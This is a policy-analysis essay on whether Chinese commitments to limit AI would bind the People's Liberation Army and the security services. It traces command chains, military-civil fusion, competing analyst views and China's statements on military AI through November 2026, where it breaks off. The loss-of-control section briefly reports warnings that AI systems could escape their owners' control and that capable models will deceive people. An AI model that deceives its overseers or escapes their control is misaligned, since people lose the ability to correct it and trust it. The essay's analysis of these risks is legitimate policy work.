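# Would a Chinese commitment to restrain AI bind the People's Liberation Army and the security services?

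## China's separate chains of command over AI

China's public rules on artificial intelligence (AI) come from civilian agencies, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The army, the intelligence service, the police and the companies that build China's weapons also develop and use AI, but the CAC commands none of them. A Chinese promise to limit AI could therefore bind a chatbot company in Hangzhou without changing what a military laboratory does. Whether it could do more depends first on the chain of command, and China's army, unusually, does not answer to the civilian government.

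### One Party, two hierarchies

The Communist Party stands above the Chinese state. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) calls China a Leninist "party-state" in which the Party rules, the government handles administration, and the Party leader outranks the head of the government at every level down to the small town. The Party also keeps committees inside other institutions, which must report to higher Party bodies, according to the Service's *China's Political System in Charts*.

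Two parallel hierarchies operate under the Party, one civilian and one military. Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet, which oversees the ministries. The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Xi Jinping chairs the CMC and leads the Party as general secretary. He is also president, but that post carries few powers. The two hierarchies meet only at the top of the Party, which in practice means Xi, and the premier cannot give the army orders.

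The Party and the state nominally have separate Central Military Commissions (CMCs). *China's National Defense in 2006* (2006), a government white paper published by CCTV, describes the two as "completely the same" in membership and function. The constitution treats the state commission separately from the State Council. In the translation published by CYRILLA, an online law database, Article 92 makes the State Council responsible to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and Article 93 gives the CMC leadership of the armed forces. The CMC's chairman personally holds final authority within it. After a series of purges, the CMC had only two members left in October 2026, Xi Jinping and General Zhang Shengmin, according to *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

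The Ministry of National Defense sits under the civilian State Council, but it commands no troops and mostly handles relations with foreign militaries. A promise about the PLA from the ministry's spokesman therefore does not come from the body that runs the PLA.

Authority over weapons research is less cleanly divided than command. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) puts the State Council in charge of leading "national defense research and production". It also has the CMC decide which weapons the forces need and work with the State Council on that research and production. Article 17 requires the two bodies to set up a mechanism for settling major defense issues between them. Unlike a soldier, who has one chain of command, an engineer building a military AI system may therefore answer to both bodies.

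### Where each agency sits

The CAC has the name of a state regulator but is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs. Chinese law allows such hybrids. NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023) gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with "only a nominal state identity" that a statute empowered to issue binding rules. The CAC's Party connection gives it more weight than an ordinary regulator would have, but no line of command into the army.

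Two conventional ministries under the State Council also handle civilian AI work. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the telecoms and computing industries, and the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy.

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the national police ministry, and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence service, are also formally State Council ministries. But the Party's Commission for Political and Legal Affairs oversees both, along with the courts and prosecutors. In March 2026 a former MSS minister led that commission, and the serving police minister was his deputy. The Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* counts the two ministries, the commission and the PLA among the levers of hard power that Xi has worked to control.

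The security ministries also help make AI policy. The Ministry of Public Security co-issues some of the rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China drafts for companies. In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His call does not amount to an offer to restrain his own ministry, since an agency can help write AI rules for others without being bound by them.

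Despite its name, the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that guards sites and responds to unrest, answers to the Central Military Commission rather than the Ministry of Public Security. An order to the ministry would therefore not cover it.

Civilian agencies under the State Council supervise the defense conglomerates, the large state-owned groups that build China's weapons and military electronics, as both owner and industry regulator. The PLA is their customer. It sets the requirements and pays for the products but does not own the companies. The later articles of the defense law, in China Justice Observer's *Law of China on National Defense*, require any organization that takes military orders to keep defense secrets. A civilian supervisor could tell a conglomerate to stop a project for the PLA, but the company would then fail to deliver what the PLA had ordered.

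### Military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion makes these chains of command harder to map, because it promotes the sharing of technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the military. The policy has a legal basis in the defense law. Article 34 lists "civil-military integration" and "priority to military products" among the principles for the defense industry, and Article 35 calls for the sharing of scientific resources. How much sharing happens is less certain. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that the program seeks to draw selected private advances into the PLA, but that its scope "remains ambiguous in practice".

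An organization's place in the chain of command is a poor guide to what its AI is for. A civilian university can do weapons research, and an army unit can buy a model that a private company trained for shoppers, so it is unclear what a promise about "civilian AI" would cover. But if the army gets its most capable models from commercial labs, a limit on those labs also restrains the army, even without its agreement, except where it can train models itself.

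### Forms and objects of a promise

From here on, "restraint commitment" means any promise by a state to limit how it develops or uses AI. These promises take several forms, which differ in whom they apply to without a further order. The comparison also includes company pledges, which are not strictly state promises, because governments often encourage them and point to them.

| Form | Who gives it | Whom it reaches without a further order |
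|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | One or more firms | The firms that signed |
| Domestic rule | The legislature, the State Council, a ministry, the CAC or the CMC | Whoever falls under the issuing body and within the text |
| Leader's statement | Xi, alone or with a foreign leader | Nobody in law, though officials below him may treat it as an instruction |
| Political declaration | Diplomats or ministers, usually with other states | Nobody in law |
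| Treaty | The state, after ratification | China as a whole under international law; each agency through domestic orders |

In China, which hierarchy has to act also depends on what the promise covers. A development limit is a promise not to build or train certain systems, such as models that need more than a set amount of computing power (compute, for short). A use limit is a promise not to use AI in certain ways, such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. Only the military side can keep a promise about nuclear launch, and the CAC's opinion of it is irrelevant. A promise about large training runs concerns everyone who owns or can rent enough computers, which includes both sides.

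The two US-China understandings of autumn 2026 show that agreements under the same heading can differ greatly. In September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, according to a White House fact sheet described in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The reported terms commit the governments to talk but set no limits.

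After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between the two leaders that was closer to a real limit on how AI is used, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's remarks leave the extent of the limit unclear. He spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then of AI not acting autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much smaller set.

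### Tracing one order through the system

If China promised that nobody in the country would train an AI model using more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, who would have to tell whom to comply?

A commercial lab would be fairly simple to bind. The CAC could put the cap in a departmental rule, a binding rule issued by a central agency, probably jointly with the industry and science ministries. The State Council could instead issue an administrative regulation, which has more legal force. Sending violators to prison would require a statute, because Article 11 of the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) reserves crimes and their punishments for national law. A statute is slower, since the legislature's Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three meetings, though it may pass one after a single meeting in an emergency. A statute is also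 easier to follow from abroad, because the Standing Committee must publish the draft for at least 30 days of comment unless its leadership decides otherwise.

A Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) rule for companies that offer AI to the public would not cover a research institute inside the Ministry of Public Security (MPS). The CAC and the MPS are roughly equal in rank, and Chinese agencies of equal rank do not take orders from each other. A cap on the institute's AI would have to come from a State Council regulation that covers government bodies as well as firms, or from the minister of public security's instruction to his own staff. In either case, the Party's political-legal commission would probably want a say. An institute inside the Ministry of State Security would need the same kind of order, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

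A military university such as the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha belongs to the CMC, and neither the CAC nor the premier can direct its research. Any order to restrain that research would have to be a military one. It would probably resemble the order Xi signed as CMC chairman in January 2024, which issued new regulations on how the armed forces make their own rules, as Xinhua reported in *Xi signs order to promulgate revised regulations on military legislation* (2024). A CMC bureau reviews military rules, while the legislature's staff review civilian regulations, as NPC Observer explains.

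In principle, the legislature could pass one AI law for everybody, including the military, since Article 23 of the defense law requires the armed forces to observe the constitution and the laws. But the CMC can propose bills, and it can obtain permission to depart from existing laws. In 2023 the Standing Committee let the CMC adjust how parts of the Criminal Procedure Law apply to the army in wartime, including the provisions on investigation, defense counsel and trial, and left the details to the CMC. NPC Observer's *The Content and Context of Chinese Military's New Authority* reproduces the decision. An AI law could easily include a clause allowing the CMC to make similar adjustments, or exempt the military outright.

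A joint decree looks more promising. In 2023 the State Council and the CMC together issued regulations on drones. Zhao (2023), in *China issues rules to manage use of drones*, counted 63 clauses covering design, production and operation. According to China Justice Observer's *China Issues Regulations for UAV Management* (2023), they apply to drone flights and related activities within China's territory. The two hierarchies can therefore jointly regulate a technology, including its design, but this doesn't necessarily mean they would agree on limits for AI. The drone rules benefit the army by keeping hobbyists and delivery firms out of its airspace, whereas a compute cap would restrict the army itself.

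The last route is a decision by the Party leadership, which stands above all three institutions and could instruct them all at once. It is probably the most effective route but also the least visible, because the Party often does not publish such decisions.

Much also depends on whom the cap applies to. If it applies to whoever trains the model, the military university would need its own order. If it applies to whoever owns the computers, a rule for commercial data centers would cover the university when it rents time from one, but not when it uses its own machines.

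### What it would mean to "bind"

People who argue about whether a Chinese promise would bind the PLA are often addressing different questions. One is whether the promise legally applies, which requires a valid text, from a body with authority over the PLA, that covers what the PLA is doing. A CAC rule on consumer chatbots fails this test however strictly the CAC enforces it. A treaty passes in one respect but may fail in another, because China would be obliged to the other parties to comply even if no laboratory director had ever received an order.

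A commitment can also bind in the sense that the people in the program do what was promised. This sense matters most to anyone worried about what the AI itself might do. Xi could stop a project with a private instruction and no legal text, and a commander who wants results could ignore a valid regulation.

A rival government will not hold back its own programs for long on trust, so it also needs to see that the promise is being obeyed. This is difficult with military AI because much of it is software that supports planning and command, which, as Stokes points out, is harder to observe with satellites than hardware is. The November understanding has this problem. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work. The PLA might already keep a human in every major decision, and might go on doing so for decades,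 but an American analyst looking at pictures of a command post could not tell.

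## Five answers and where they disagree

Analysts, officials and scholars give roughly five answers to whether a Chinese restraint commitment would bind the PLA and the security services. Few of them address that question directly. Most write about whether the United States should negotiate with China over AI at all, and their view of the army follows from their reasons for or against negotiating. The answers also overlap. For instance, an American think tank that opposes any binding AI deal and a reporter for a Beijing newspaper give much the same explanation of why military AI is hard to limit.

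### The promise would stop at the civilian ministries

The most pessimistic answer is based on how few people in China could object if the army ignored a promise. In the United States, according to an article in Lawfare, courts, companies, researchers, journalists and civil society groups all shape AI policy alongside the federal government. In China the state suppresses dissent, and people have little say over the technology it builds in their name. Chinese companies and scientists can't easily object either because, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain them.

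China launched a body devoted to AI safety, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but it is in no position to inspect a military laboratory. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association is a coalition of existing institutes without dedicated staff or its own budget, and it serves mainly as China's voice in international discussions.

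The argument has three premises:

1. The agencies that write China's AI rules cannot give orders to the army.
2. Only the Party leadership can order the army and the security services to comply.
3. Nobody outside the Party can make it give that order, or stop it from withdrawing the order later.

If all three hold, a promise restrains the army and the security services only as long as the leadership finds it useful. Meanwhile, the civilian ministries could keep enforcing it against chatbot companies, and foreigners might mistake this for compliance.

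Hardly anyone disputes that the CAC cannot command the PLA, so the pessimists' argument rests on the lack of an outside enforcer. That lack is real, but it does not prove that a commitment would fail to bind the PLA. Soldiers obey mostly because of their superiors, not judges. The Soviet Union had no independent courts either, yet it stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after signing the 1963 test ban treaty.

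### A promise from Xi himself would bind

On the opposite view, the missing courts hardly matter because Xi sits at the top of every hierarchy. If he personally promised that the PLA would not do something, a general who did it anyway would be defying Xi, not a regulator.

Generals have reason to take that seriously. In January 2026 the Defense Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the CMC's vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. According to War on the Rocks, their removal left only one of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022.

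Chinese officials also treat the leaders as central. In July 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the strategic guidance of head-of-state diplomacy "irreplaceable" in US-China relations. He added that China was willing to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). Some Americans who want more talks hold a similar view. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) favored reaffirming the leaders' commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, then having experts work out what it means in practice. By proposing that second step, CNAS implicitly concedes that the commitment had not yet changed what any officer was supposed to do.

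The main objection comes from people who study bureaucracies. Somebody has to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize the follow-up. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that without agencies that can do this, a leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process". Washington has the same problem, where much of the agency leadership changes every four years.

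Xi undoubtedly heads every chain of command. The weak points are whether he wants the limit enough to enforce it and whether he would find out if somebody broke it. He might make a promise to improve the mood of a summit, without much caring whether anyone keeps it. The purge shows that he can clearly punish his generals, but he may now have fewer people around him who would tell him what a laboratory is doing.

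This camp and the pessimists agree that only the Party can restrain the army. They part over whether its leader would.

### Only what outsiders can check counts

A group of mostly American writers thinks that the wording of a promise, and even who makes it, matters much less than whether anyone can detect a violation. In their view, naming the PLA in the text makes little difference if nobody can inspect its data centers.

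Some of them conclude that the United States should talk but sign nothing. *AI Dialogue with China*, which the think tank R Street published shortly before the Trump-Xi summit of May 2026, bases this on two historical cases. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships. Japan quit the agreement in 1934 and built what it liked. By then the others had spent years designing their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history, and the countries that complied didn't notice.

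The Soviet case is the better precedent for this argument. Battleships are easy to count, and Japan left the naval treaty openly, so that treaty is mostly a warning about rivals who withdraw. R Street's main claim, which does not depend on the naval treaty, is that formal limits on AI would restrain whichever side is honest. AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, and a research program that complies with a treaty looks just like one that doesn't. R Street accepts hotlines, voluntary norms and regular talks because none of these would slow American development.

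Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, adds reasons to expect China to cheat. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about dangerous models, and uses safety talks to seek access to American technology. He says the Americans sent technical experts to the two governments' 2024 meeting on AI, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. He also reports that leading PLA strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Moscow's concessions contributed to the Soviet decline.

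Mark Beall heard something similar in Beijing. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026), he recalls reminding a Chinese counterpart how slowly Washington and Moscow had learned to cooperate on nuclear weapons after 1962. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

McGuire does allow one exception. He thinks China would be much more likely to comply if the United States tightened its chip controls and pulled far enough ahead, because China would fear that superior American AI could detect a violation and help punish it. This is hard to square with his statement that any agreement would be impossible to verify, but presumably he means impossible under present conditions. He put the American lead at eight months and hoped to extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*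 that by December 2026 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the conditions McGuire wants do not seem to be getting closer.

Others share the same worry and want to sign an agreement. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Tech insiders are building bunkers* called on Trump and Xi to conclude a strong one before competition leads to humans losing control of AI. Some hawkish analysts who worry about AI safety argue that adversaries can make such deals, since Washington and Moscow did so during the Cold War. Robert Wright, who describes their view in Nonzero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, doubts that this kind of narrow deal would be enough. He also wants close economic, cultural and scientific ties, because they bring what he calls "organic transparency".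 Such transparency is probably easier to achieve in a university department than in a PLA command center. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes the more modest "AI safety in parallel".

The dispute crosses party lines. In May 2026 the Republican senator James Lankford backed talks that could lead to some kind of international agreement, while the Democrat Richard Blumenthal told Semafor he was not sure China was a trustworthy partner.

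Supporters and opponents of signing disagree partly about how much cheating inspectors, satellites and intelligence services could detect. They also differ in which mistake they fear more. If the United States signs and China cheats, China gains an advantage. If neither signs, both keep racing, and someone who thinks the race itself could end in disaster will accept a treaty that lets a fair amount of cheating go undetected.

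### Limits on civilian labs and chips would reach the army anyway

A fourth answer is that nobody needs to bind the PLA directly. One version relies on the army's suppliers. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, studied procurement documents the PLA had published over three years and found requests to deploy language models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other companies. The developers trained many of these models, including DeepSeek's, on chips designed by American companies.

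The labs in turn depend on scarce chips, so a cap on chips would slow the army as surely as a cap on the labs would. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* likewise supports strict export controls, on the grounds that they would impede China's AI development and do little to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency, which is under way with or without them.

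Washington imposes export controls, so they are not a Chinese commitment, and part of their appeal is that Beijing doesn't have to keep its word. A limit that China placed on its own labs would use the same dependence but would need Beijing's cooperation. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that the two governments should cooperate soon. When Washington used tariffs and export controls to pull American firms out of China, most rerouted their business and stayed.

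All of this assumes that the PLA needs the commercial labs. CSET's own *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* gives some reason to doubt that, because it found that state-owned firms still lead in AI-related defense contracts, although newer suppliers play a substantial role. A cap on new training runs would also slow the PLA's progress without removing the models it already has.

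The other version relies on fear of losing control of AI. Unlike a working nuclear weapon, an AI system that escapes control is not useful to its owner, even if that owner is the PLA, so China might hold back from the most dangerous systems for its own sake. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit concerned with this risk, collects Chinese statements that express similar fears. In July 2026 Xi called for constantly refining "measures to forestall loss of control". China's UN ambassador told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to press the stop button at critical moments, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

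After six days in China in April 2026, three American researchers wrote in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* that they were convinced there was a basis for structured talks on loss of control of AI.

These statements show that senior people in China know about the danger. It is much less clear that they would stop a military project over it. AI Frontiers concludes that frontier safety comes second to AI development and economic growth in China. The people who build the systems would also have to share the fear, and they may well believe that their own system is under control. The fear also covers only some of what the PLA might build, since a drone swarm that does exactly what its commander wants would not alarm Beijing, though it would alarm Taiwan.

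### China keeps its word, and its rivals should accept the same limits

Chinese officials and scholars mostly reject the suspicion behind the question. The government sets out its position in the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper that also covers AI. According to Asia News Network's *China releases white paper on arms control in new era*, it commits China to arms control centered on the United Nations and describes Chinese defense policy as purely defensive. "A stronger Chinese military always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces," the white paper says. A government that believes this has little reason to hold back its own army's AI while others press ahead. Guo's op-ed *White Paper on Arms Control in New Era Demonstrates Responsibility of China* (2025) cites the white paper as proof that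 China behaves as a responsible major power.

Li Chijiang, an arms control official at the Foreign Ministry, told an international summit in Spain that China's policy on military AI is to keep weapons under human control and stay out of an AI arms race. He also said that China will continue "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into its forces. Neither China nor the United States signed the summit's declaration. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes an article by Jin Liang, a reporter for the *Beijing Daily*, that explains why. Jin writes that China needs room to develop military AI and suspects that the rules favor the countries that are ahead. Both powers, according to Jin, also fear that a rival would break its commitments, which military secrecy makes hard to verify. Apart from the suspicion about unfair rules,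 this explanation is close to R Street's.

Scholars writing in their own names are more willing to treat the two countries as alike. Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that neither side will give up a military advantage in AI on its own initiative. Qi finds the American and Chinese principles for responsible military AI compatible in spirit, and wants the two governments to discuss codes of conduct and a channel for reporting accidents.

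Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University describes a security dilemma, in which each country's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), she proposes that both sides define their red lines and recognize each other's. She cites the 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons as a precedent.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes reciprocity a condition of cooperation. She writes that China would exchange information on safety incidents and testing methods, but would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone. The newsletter post *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, which quotes her, notes that such views are not official policy, though they help shape the debate. Cai also warns against treating civilian AI and cloud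 services as security matters. Accepting her view would rule out much of what advocates of chip controls want.

This position holds that China has kept its arms control promises and that every major power shields its military AI from outside rules. It concludes that nobody has grounds to demand more of the PLA than the American armed forces accept, and that China would honor a limit that applied equally to both. Some Americans accept the point about equal treatment. The RealClearWire op-ed *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026) argues that Washington should require formal civilian approval for AI in lethal targeting before it demands the same transparency from the CMC.

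But equal terms do not guarantee compliance, so the argument relies on China's record, which McGuire calls poor. The scholars' proposals for the near future also fall short of the principle. In the essay collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao writes that transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities will be hard to achieve soon. He recommends building on agreed principles in military matters, such as human control of nuclear weapons, and leaving more substantive cooperation to civilian fields. This is close to what the pessimists predict, although Sun presents it as prudence on both sides.

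### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and evidence could settle at least some of it.

1. Do China's AI laws, or the promises it has made abroad, cover the PLA, the intelligence service and the police at all? The pessimists expect them to stop short. Those who trust in Xi's authority think an order from him could make up for a gap in the text.
2. Can Xi make the army and the security services comply, and would he learn of it if they didn't? If he can't, a promise from him is worth little more than one from the Foreign Ministry.
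3. How far do military and security programs depend on commercial models, foreign-designed chips and civilian data centers? The case for limiting only the civilian side fails if the PLA can train good models by itself.
4. How has China behaved under earlier agreements that restricted its army or its spies? Chinese officials and McGuire give opposite accounts, and both can't be right, though the record may differ from one treaty to another.
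5. Do the United States and Europe exempt their own armies and intelligence agencies from AI rules? If they do, this would not show that China keeps its promises, but it would weaken the case for asking China to go first.
6. What could outsiders detect? A large data center is easier to find than a change in the software of a command post, so the answer probably differs between a development limit and a use limit. It matters most to R Street and McGuire. Someone who expects China to hold back out of fear of losing control needs it less, because on that view China would restrain itself even with nobody watching.

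## What China has promised on military AI

China has been making statements about military AI for about ten years. Most came from Foreign Ministry diplomats, who cannot give the army orders, and a few came from Xi, who commands it. Nearly all the statements concern how armies use AI and do not address which systems an army may build.

### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Since 2014 diplomats in Geneva have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. China is a party to it. In 2016 the Chinese delegation pointed to the ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for a binding rule on autonomous weapons. In April 2018 it said it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons, but stressed that the ban should apply only to their use, so the PLA could have continued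 to design, build and store them.

Much also depends on which weapons count. In a position paper of the same month, China listed five characteristics:

1. The weapon carries enough of a payload to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
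5. It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

Presumably a weapon has to have all five, because some of them on their own would cover ordinary weapons. An artillery shell, for example, can kill, and nobody can stop it once it is in the air.

In a 2022 working paper, China used the same list to define the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons it wanted to ban. China classed a weapon as "acceptable", however autonomous, if humans keep control of it, can suspend it at any time and can use it within the laws of war.

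Suppose a soldier sends a drone into an area ten kilometers across to find and destroy enemy radars. The drone picks its own targets, and nobody approves the strikes. It is probably acceptable under the Chinese definition because the soldier can recall it, it attacks only radars, and its software doesn't change during the flight. Many campaigners for a ban would object to it because no human chooses whom it kills.

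Armies have little use for a weapon that fits the definition, since a machine that nobody can stop and that attacks anything might well attack its own side. And the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. So China has offered to give up very little. Its condition that humans can suspend an acceptable weapon at any time is more demanding. If the PLA took that literally, it would need to keep a link to every autonomous weapon even when an enemy was jamming radio signals.

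In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. China was one of 11 countries that abstained, although the resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views.

### The 2021 paper and the first two summits

China's main statement on military AI in general is a position paper that its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted to a conference of the same treaty in December 2021. In it, China called on all countries, especially major powers, to develop and use military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. China also said that weapon systems should stay under human control, that people should be able to halt them at any time, and that the military use of AI data should be restricted.

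These demands apply to everyone, and the paper contains nothing specific to the PLA. It does not define prudence or human control, and nothing in it would require the PLA to cancel a project.

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 governments, including China and the United States, endorsed its short, non-binding call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a longer "blueprint for action". China attended but did not endorse it.

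The blueprint is also non-binding but more specific. One clause would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. That covers more than the final decision, since a radar operator who reports incoming missiles is informing that decision.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Two months after Seoul, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had taken the same position in 2022, and American officials had urged China to match it.

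Of China's statements on military AI, this one probably has the best claim to bind the PLA, because it came from the chairman of the CMC and concerns something only the PLA could do. It may not have required much change, since PLA writers generally want a human commander to make the final decision anyway.

The statement covers only the decision to launch, which a human has to make. AI may still detect the missile, judge how reliable the warning is and recommend a response. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, lists early warning, command and control, and decision-making among the military applications of AI that interest China, in both conventional and nuclear forces.

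According to Yuan, Chinese analysts also warn that AI could leave less time for decisions and produce wrong assessments from poor or biased data. They add that neither side can easily predict the other's AI, because nobody can see how it reaches its conclusions. An officer with five minutes to judge a machine's warning would probably do what the machine recommended, even though he would formally be in control.

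The Seoul clause would have covered some of this. China did not endorse the blueprint but later accepted the narrower sentence in Lima, as one would expect if the PLA wanted AI in its early warning systems. But the blueprint covered many other subjects, and any of them could have been China's reason for not endorsing it.

### From the white paper to the Defense Ministry

On military AI, the November 2025 arms control white paper largely repeats the 2021 principles. It has more authority than an ambassador's paper because it is formal government policy, but it is still a civilian document and not an order to the troops.

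At the third military AI summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the declaration, Geopolitechs reported. The Foreign Ministry's Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, presented China's own principles. He urged countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage" and to regulate military AI in tiers. He also said China would "maintain policy transparency". That promise is unusual because outsiders could check whether China keeps it. China could, for example, publish the PLA's rules on who may approve an attack by an autonomous weapon.

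According to Geopolitechs, the *Beijing Daily* reporter Jin Liang wrote that China had doubts about vague terms in the declaration, such as "responsible use". This objection is strange because the Chinese government's own papers call for prudence and responsibility without defining either. Jin's other explanation, that China needs room to develop military AI, seems more likely to be the real reason.

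In March 2026, a Chinese Defense Ministry spokesperson said that military AI should be human-led, according to MLex's *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control*. The spokesperson was responding to reports of unrestricted AI use by the American military. The statement is weak evidence of a limit on China's own military, because it was a response to reports about another country's and the ministry does not command the PLA.

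### The US and Chinese texts of September 2026

In 2026 China also began to discuss AI with the Trump administration. The two governments agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson placed it under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent has done much of the talking for the American side. The two governments are unlikely to negotiate limits on the PLA through an arrangement between trade officials.

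Xi visited Washington later that month. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the talks on September 24, he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI and that AI "must be kept under human control". His remarks do not distinguish between civilian and military AI. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes this account along with a post from a few hours earlier, in which Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. If Trump was right about China, neither leader went into the meeting seeking a limit on AI.

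Both governments published the results on September 26, and their texts agree on most points about AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a four-paragraph official summary, both announce the dialogue and the incident channel and schedule the next round for November at the latest.

The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua called it artificial intelligence. The difference in name matters little in itself, but it shows that an American account of what Xi agreed to can contain something the Chinese account leaves out. This happened again in November, on a much more important point.

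Neither text defines an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Berkowitz pointed out that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November there was no public information on who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

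China's Foreign Ministry announced, as a separate item from the AI channel, that the two governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communications and crisis prevention between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The one-page Chinese statement gave few details, and nothing in the reported terms connects the memorandum with AI. It is unclear whether, if a PLA drone fired on an American ship because its software had misidentified the target, Beijing would report this through the AI channel, through the military one or not at all.

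The American government did not seek much more than this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. So the absence of a limit on the PLA in the September texts is poor evidence that China refused one.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Before the next meeting between the leaders, Bessent said he expected the AI dialogue to lead the two sides to share methods for testing models and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not mention the armed forces in that remark.

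Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. The meeting, their third of the year, lasted about an hour, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On CNBC the next day, Bessent summed up their understanding on military AI as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne.

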